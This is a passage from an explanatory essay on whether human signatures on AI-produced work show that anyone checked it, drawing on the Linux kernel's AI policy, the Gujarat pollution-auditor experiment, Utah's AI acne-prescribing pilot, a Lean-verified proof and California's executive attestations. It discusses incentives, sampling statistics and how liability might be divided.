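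Radiologists don't agree on who should be responsible for AI's mistakes. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41% wanted radiologists to share it with the manufacturer.

### Who can sign for AI-written code?

Programmers also sign for their work, although usually without the threat of a lawsuit. Anyone who proposes a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, must add a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. The line was mainly a promise about where the code came from, so a contributor could sign truthfully without promising that the code worked.

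The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally make that certification. It requires the person who submits the code to review everything the AI generated and take full responsibility for it.

According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the kernel's policy on AI code grew out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. Sasha Levin, the developer who offered to write the policy down, didn't commit to enforcing it. A maintainer can't easily tell whether a contributor read the code, so the contributor's signature, like other certification signatures, is weak evidence that they checked it.

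The rules for AI-assisted bug reports require something easier to verify. For any bug that isn't trivial, the AI assistant must try to create a reproducer, a test that makes the bug happen. It must also write a fix, build it and test it, and state clearly if it couldn't do any of this. According to the document, maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. A maintainer who receives a reproducer can run it to see whether the bug is real, which takes much less effort than reasoning through the code.

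Companies have also considered having senior staff review AI-assisted work before it reaches customers, though the most famous example is disputed. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that, after a series of outages, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI false, and told Rogelberg (2026), for *‘Proceed with caution’*, that these engineers didn't need senior approval. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report, describes a broader 90-day "reset" in which engineers needed two reviews for changes to 335 important systems.

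Whatever Amazon did, a rule like the one in the *Financial Times* would quickly run into the 72-second problem. A senior engineer who supervises eight people, each submitting ten changes a day, has 80 changes to approve. Even with no other work, that leaves six minutes per change in an eight-hour day.

The approver might not be able to see the problem. Amazon says only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer who looked only at the resulting change might have found it reasonable, unless they knew the wiki was out of date.

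Neither the kernel's policy nor Amazon's statement gives figures on how long reviewers spend on AI-assisted changes or how many defects they catch. Researchers could eventually use the kernel's records to compare how often AI-assisted and ordinary changes later need repairs. The Linux kernel documentation calls for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model, and a "Fixes" line already identifies the earlier change that a repair corrects. The comparison would depend on contributors honestly disclosing their use of AI, and it would have to account for the difficulty of the changes.

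### When the AI is better than the signer

So far, the signer has been the one who catches the AI's mistakes. But a signer can also introduce mistakes, and this matters more as AI improves. Let p be the share of drafts that contain an error, c the share of those errors that the signer corrects, and h the share of correct drafts that the signer makes wrong. Human editing reduces the total number of errors only if

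p × c > (1 − p) × h

Suppose the signer corrects half of the errors but introduces errors into 2% of the correct drafts. If 10% of drafts are wrong, editing cuts the error rate to 6.8%. If only 2% are wrong, the same editing raises it to almost 3%. In the earlier experiment on image concerns, people who overruled the AI system made their answers worse in this way.

This is a good argument against making signers edit for the sake of it, but a weaker one against having them read the work. A signer in doubt can look up the answer or ask a colleague before changing anything, which should lower h. It also matters which errors signers correct, because catching one missed blood clot outweighs spoiling the wording of many messages.

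AI can also do much of the checking. In the example of 400 documents with 20 errors, suppose a second AI system reads them all and flags 30 as suspicious, including 16 of the 20 with errors. The signer has 16 minutes for each flagged document instead of 72 seconds for each of the 400. If the signer corrects all 16 errors, four documents go out with errors, compared with 16 when the signer skimmed everything.

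The benefit of having one AI system check another's work depends on the two making different mistakes. If neither is told that a floor will hold a paper archive, both will approve a floor that is too weak for it. Using a different company's model may help catch errors specific to one model, but it can't supply a fact missing from the file. An engineer who attended the meeting with the client can supply that fact, even if the AI is better at every calculation.

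The signer also hasn't read the other 370 documents, four of which (1.1%) contain an error. This kind of figure made mock jurors more sympathetic to radiologists, but somebody has to measure it by carefully examining documents that the AI passed. Otherwise, the signer doesn't know whether the AI missed four errors or 40. Even if the error rate is known, a certificate stating "I have reviewed this document" would be false for all 370.

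## What would make a signature on AI-produced work evidence that someone checked it?

A signature is good evidence of a check only if people who haven't checked the work seldom sign. Suppose half of the people asked to sign documents check them first. If everyone signs, half of the signed documents are unchecked, and a reader learns nothing from the signature. If 95% of those who check their documents sign them, but only 20% of the others do, about 83% of the signed documents have been checked.

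An employer or regulator can widen this gap by making it easier for honest signers to check and riskier for anyone to sign without checking. Several rules would help, though all have drawbacks.

### Time, access and the freedom to refuse

The simplest rule is a limit on how much one person can sign, such as 48 documents a day if a proper check takes ten minutes. A regulator can enforce this just by counting signatures. But a single limit is expensive because the employer needs more signers, and crude because a routine letter may take two minutes to check and a treatment plan an hour. The employer could set better limits by timing careful people on each type of document. It shouldn't raise the limits just because the AI system improves, since a draft with fewer errors takes about as long to check.

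Signers also need the material the draft was based on. An engineer who sees only the finished drawings can't discover that one room will hold a heavy archive. With access to the client's emails and the site records, a signer can catch a larger share of the errors. But this access also exposes private information to more people, and signers need time to read the emails and records.

The signer must also be able to refuse without losing pay or their job, which Debby Day couldn't count on at Cigna. If nobody can refuse, everyone signs, and a signature is no evidence that anyone checked the work. Refusals cause delays, and nervous signers may reject sound work. An employer could also take a rejected document to someone more willing to sign. To prevent this, the objection should stay attached to the document, so that the next signer has to explain why it no longer applies.

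### Naming the checks and keeping a record

"I have reviewed this brief" could describe an hour's work or a glance. "I looked up all 30 cases and read the passages we rely on" is much easier to disprove if it is false, and it gives the signer specific checks to do. But signers may do only those checks, and a list written for last year's AI system may not cover the mistakes this year's system makes.

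The employer should also keep a record that the signer doesn't write, such as the audit logs in hospitals' record systems. An investigator can use it to find documents that people signed without reading, even if those documents contain no errors. Otherwise, the failure to read comes to light only if a document turns out to be wrong. A log can't prove that the signer was thinking, because a signer can leave a file open without reading it. Keeping one also means watching employees closely, and lawyers for an injured client can demand to see it. Some companies would therefore rather not have a log, so a regulator may have to require it.

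### Back-checks and planted errors

Back-checks work best if someone independent of the signer chooses documents at random and works from the original material before looking at the signer's conclusion. Failing a back-check also has to have serious consequences. In New York, it usually led only to a meeting and some corrections.

In the earlier example, 5% of drafts contained an error and a $75 check was worthwhile once 3.75% of missed errors were traced to the signer. Back-checking one document in 20 would be enough if the back-checkers found every error. But if only 0.5% of drafts contained an error, the employer would have to back-check more than a third of all documents, which would duplicate much of the work.

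Planting errors is cheaper. At that 0.5% error rate and a 10% chance that an error is traced, the check saves the signer an average of only $20. Suppose the employer also plants an error in 2% of drafts and deducts $5,000 from the signer's bonus for each one missed. Checking catches 80% of the planted errors, so it saves the signer another 2% × 80% × $5,000, or $80. The check is now worth $100 to the signer and costs $75. Airports use a similar method, adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

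Planted errors also measure how well a signer checks. If a signer catches 40 out of 50, their true detection rate is probably between 66% and 90%. The study of doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages used planted errors this way.

Planting errors to test signers can go wrong. If the software fails to remove a planted error before the work goes out, the employer sends a client a mistake it made on purpose. Signers may also resent the tests, or learn to recognise planted errors while still missing real ones.

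### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that back-checks can change behaviour comes from India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the regulator.

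This system's rules already limited each team to 15 plants a year, or about 45 days of visits, and let the regulator end an auditor's certification for a false report. But the plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported. When independent teams measured the pollution again, they found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit.

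The researchers randomly put about half of the 473 plants under a different system for two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

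Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest firms. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings vary. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

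The experiment changed several incentives at once, so we can't tell from it how much the back-checks achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who wants the plant's business next year has a reason to be lenient even with back-checks, and higher pay alone does little to stop bribes. There is some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

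The legal penalties for a false audit were the same under both systems, so tougher liability can't explain the results. A signer of AI-produced work is often in the same position as Gujarat's old auditors, because the company that wants the signature also pays the signer and can replace them. But assigning signers at random wouldn't suit engineers, who have to be in charge of a design from the start. Assigning the back-checkers at random and paying them from a central fund would make more sense. Back-checking will be harder in some professions than it was in Gujarat, because two competent doctors are more likely to disagree about a diagnosis than two laboratories are about a water sample.

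### Penalties that insurance doesn't absorb

The pay of the most and least accurate auditors in Gujarat differed by only 17,500 rupees (about $350) per audit. That penalty is tiny compared with 20 years in prison, but the auditors could expect to face it. Insurance could easily cancel out such a penalty. In the earlier example, checking would be worthwhile only if the signer personally bore at least $18,750 of a $50,000 loss.

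Leaving signers underinsured is unfair to anyone harmed by an error, because the signer may not have the money to compensate them. It would be better if insurance compensated the victim in full and a signer who skipped the stated checks faced a separate penalty that no policy can cover, such as suspension. But suspended signers can lose their livelihood, so fewer people will want the job.

### What a clean sample can show

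Back-checks can also measure how often signed documents are wrong. If the true error rate is e, the chance that n random documents contain no errors is

(1 − e)ⁿ

To say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of documents contain errors, back-checkers need to examine at least 299 random documents and find no errors. If 1% of documents contained errors, the chance that all 299 would be clean is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. If the back-checkers find one error, they need a total sample of 473 to support the same claim.

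Smaller error rates take much more work to establish. The last column assumes ten minutes per document.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean documents needed | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 contain an error | 299 | 50 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 499 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4,993 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 500,000 hours |

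The calculation also assumes that the back-checkers notice every error. If they catch 80%, a clean sample of 299 supports only the claim that the error rate is below 1.25%.

Sampling works well for errors that are fairly common and not too harmful, but badly for rare disasters. If one design in 10,000 would bring down a footbridge, a sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including one. A 1% error rate may be fine if the errors are clumsy sentences, but not if they are missed blood clots. Someone therefore has to check every document for the most dangerous errors, or the employer has to stop the AI system from producing that kind of document.

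A sample is also evidence only about the system that produced it. Suppose a clinic checks 299 letters in September and finds them all clean, then the supplier replaces the AI model on 1 October. The new model may be better on average but make a mistake that the old one never made, so the clinic has to check a new sample. A clinic that sends 300 letters a month and gets a new model every month would have to check almost every letter to support the 1% claim. A clinic also needs a new sample if it starts using the system for a new kind of patient.

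### Vouching for a document or for the system

A signer who has checked only a sample can't truthfully say that they reviewed every document, but they can certify the process. They could write, for example, "This system wrote 9,000 letters in October. I compared a random sample of 299 with the patients' records and found no serious errors." Section 302 of Sarbanes–Oxley also makes officers vouch for a process, their companies' controls, but doesn't require them to give a figure that somebody else could test.

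Process certification is the only realistic choice for 9,000 routine letters. Item certification is better for a bridge or a course of chemotherapy, because one mistake could kill someone and the signer can spend a day on it. An employer can combine the two by having someone sign individually for the dangerous documents and certify a sample of the others. But a patient who receives a wrong letter may be unhappy to learn that nobody read it. The signer can also approve a process certificate without checking anything, by accepting a subordinate's summary of the sample instead of looking at the letters.

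### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying to move gradually from having a physician check every AI-issued prescription to having one check a sample. In October 2026, it began letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a sample each week. The system is already prescribing for some patients, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

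The physician can stop a mistake before it reaches any of the first 100 patients, but for the next 400 can only correct it afterward, for instance by telling the patient to stop using a cream. Correcting mistakes afterward is acceptable for acne but wouldn't be for chemotherapy.

If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the error rate is probably below 3%. If they find none for all 500 patients, it is probably below 0.6%. These estimates assume that the physician catches every mistake, which is doubtful if they see the AI system's choice before forming their own view, as most of the nurses in the medication study did. The estimates also assume that later patients resemble the first 500.

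Even 500 patients are too few to rule out a rare but serious harm. If one prescription in 10,000 caused a dangerous reaction, a group that size would have only a 5% chance of including a case. The short list of skin treatments probably protects patients from such harms better than the weekly sample does. If Nolla Health makes a major change to its AI system, the physician should go back to approving every prescription for a while.

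The state makes the company share responsibility with the physician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which lasts 12 months, makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. The company's terms of service can't exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from what the AI system produces. The agreement also provides for outside auditors, vetted by the state, to receive anonymised patient data.

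### Letting a machine check the proof

Sometimes a computer can do nearly all the checking. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He produced the proof with Anthropic's AI system Claude. It is 17 million lines long, and at ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 working years to read it.

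Nobody had to check the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by hand, because it is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 parts compiled without errors, and that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

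A computer can confirm that a proof is valid without confirming that it proves what people think it does. Suppose somebody tries to prove that there are infinitely many primes but accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. The computer will accept a valid proof of something trivial. According to lecture notes from Adam Mickiewicz University's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, the one thing a proof checker can't guarantee is that the statement means what the mathematician meant.

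People therefore still had to check the theorem's statement, which is short enough to read. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded it to suit the proof. Two separate programs then confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.

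A day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified on the Lean community blog that the statement and the proof were both correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Their certificate is better evidence of checking than most professional seals, even though it carries no threat of punishment. It lists each check, dozens of people had compiled the proof and got the same result, and anyone who doubts it can rerun the checks. The maintainers did not claim that anyone understands the proof yet.

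Most professionals can copy only part of this, because most of their work has no exact statement to check against. Structural software can confirm that a floor will carry the load someone typed in, which leaves the engineer to confirm that the load is right. A computer can look up every citation in a brief, which leaves the lawyer to read what the cases decided. The signer then has much less to check, and the certificate should say which parts the machine checked and which the signer did.

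### What executives sign about AI

California has introduced a signature requirement for executives whose companies use personal data in risky ways, including some uses of AI, under rules that took effect in January 2026. A covered company must assess the risks before it uses personal data to train automated decision-making technology, according to Ridgway, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *California's Risk Assessment and Cybersecurity Audit Certification Requirements*. Wilson (2025), in *Clarifying CCPA Requirements*, writes that it must also do so before it uses such technology for a significant decision about someone, such as whether to give them a loan.

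A senior executive then has to sign a summary for the state's privacy agency under penalty of perjury. According to the compliance site myctrl.tools, the executive attests that the company "has conducted a risk assessment" and that the information submitted is "true and correct". The executive doesn't attest that the AI system is safe or accurate, so the attestation could be true even if the system is bad.

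The rules are fairly demanding in other respects. The signer must know enough about the assessment to provide accurate information, so an executive who never looked at it would be making a false statement. Workplace Privacy Report explains that the company must also record who reviewed and approved the assessment, with their positions and the date. The agency can ask for the full report. But a list of approvers doesn't show what any of them checked. Perjury also generally requires a deliberate lie, so an executive who sincerely believed a careless assessment probably hasn't committed it.

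The rules for cybersecurity audits are stronger in requiring a qualified, independent auditor to do the work. But they are weaker on disclosure, because the company sends the agency only the executive's attestation and contact details, and the agency has to use legal compulsion to get the audit report. Companies must keep their audit documents for at least five years, according to Alston & Bird (2026).

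Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, advise companies to find and fix problems early, which is presumably what the state wants. They also suggest that lawyers draft the summary "without volunteering detail that invites unnecessary scrutiny", and that the final audit report describe the company's security after the repairs. This is sensible legal advice, but following it leaves out the list of errors somebody caught, which is some of the best evidence that anyone checked. Nobody knows yet whether the attestations make executives check more, because the first ones aren't due until April 2028.

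Laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful AI models rely more on the company than on a signer. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further by requiring annual independent audits. OpenAI backs the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

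The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers, but no certificate for an executive to sign. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess continuously whether they were controlling catastrophic risks well enough.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This would give verifiers a reason to look for problems and record them, unlike a knowledge standard, which discourages signers from looking.

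However, the developers would hire their own verifiers, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The bill bars a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and requires licensed verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. Gujarat's experience suggests that Congress should also consider having someone else choose and pay the verifiers, and recheck a random sample of their work.

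### Signers who only absorb blame

Critics of human sign-off worry that a signer who can't really check the work is there only to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. By taking the blame, the signer protects the company that built or bought the AI system.

This fairly describes someone who has 72 seconds per document, no access to the records and no power to refuse. Punishing that person wouldn't have prevented the error. It might even make errors more likely, because the employer can keep overloading its signers while they take the punishment.

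A signature would be evidence of checking if signers were liable only for checks they could have done. A court or licensing board could ask whether the signer had enough time and the material needed to check the work, and was free to refuse to sign. If not, the employer should bear the whole loss. An employer that wanted to share liability with its signers would then have to give them a real chance to check, and keep records to prove it. Some employers will still assign a signer 400 documents and falsely record a generous time for each, so managers should not be able to edit the logs.

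### Would good people take the job?

Careful people may decline to sign if they could lose their careers over a mistake they had no way of finding, and the job may then go to whoever worries least. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects this reluctance to matter in California. Its *Now It's Personal* notes that the rules already limit the pool of possible signers, since an executive team often has a dozen members or fewer, and that the consequences for the signer could be significant.

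If nobody qualified will sign for an AI system's bridge designs, the company has learned that something may be wrong with either the designs or the working conditions. But it still needs signers, and it can make the job more attractive without making the signature meaningless. In the earlier example, strict liability cost a careful signer $50 per document for errors that a competent check would have missed. If completing the stated checks protected signers from that liability, a careful signer would pay only the $75 for the check, while one who skipped it would still face $250 in expected penalties. This works only if the stated checks cover the kinds of mistakes the AI system makes, so somebody has to update the list of checks when the system starts making new ones.

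### Making the company or the developer liable

It may be better to hold the company liable, because only the company can fix some of the causes, such as having too few signers. In the earlier example, an employer has 400 documents a day, 20 of them with an error, and a single signer who skims them all misses 16 of the errors. If 10% of missed errors are traced and each traced error costs $50,000, the expected loss is $80,000 a day. Nine signers who checked every document properly would miss four errors, for an expected loss of $20,000 a day. If a signer's day costs $3,600, the eight extra signers would cost $28,800 a day and save $60,000.

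A company can also pay more than an individual can, which matters if an error does $5 million of damage. But it can't go to prison or lose a professional licence, and it may decide that paying occasional damages is cheaper than checking. Making the company liable also doesn't assign any particular employee to check a particular document. Managers would have to do that, and they might well do it by requiring someone to sign.

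The developer of the AI system is best placed to fix mistakes that the system makes for every customer, such as inventing court cases, because one repair could prevent errors at thousands of law firms. But the developer usually can't know that a floor will be used to store an archive, and if it had to pay for every bad result, customers would have less reason to check.

It would make sense to divide liability according to who could have prevented the error. The developer would answer for known defects that it hid or failed to fix, the employer for overloading its signers or choosing an unsuitable system, and the signer for claiming to have done checks that they didn't do. This would lead to arguments about fault, and an injured patient shouldn't have to wait for those to be settled, so the employer could compensate the patient first and then recover some of the money from the developer. The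 signer's penalty would mostly be suspension or loss of their licence, because few signers could afford the damages.
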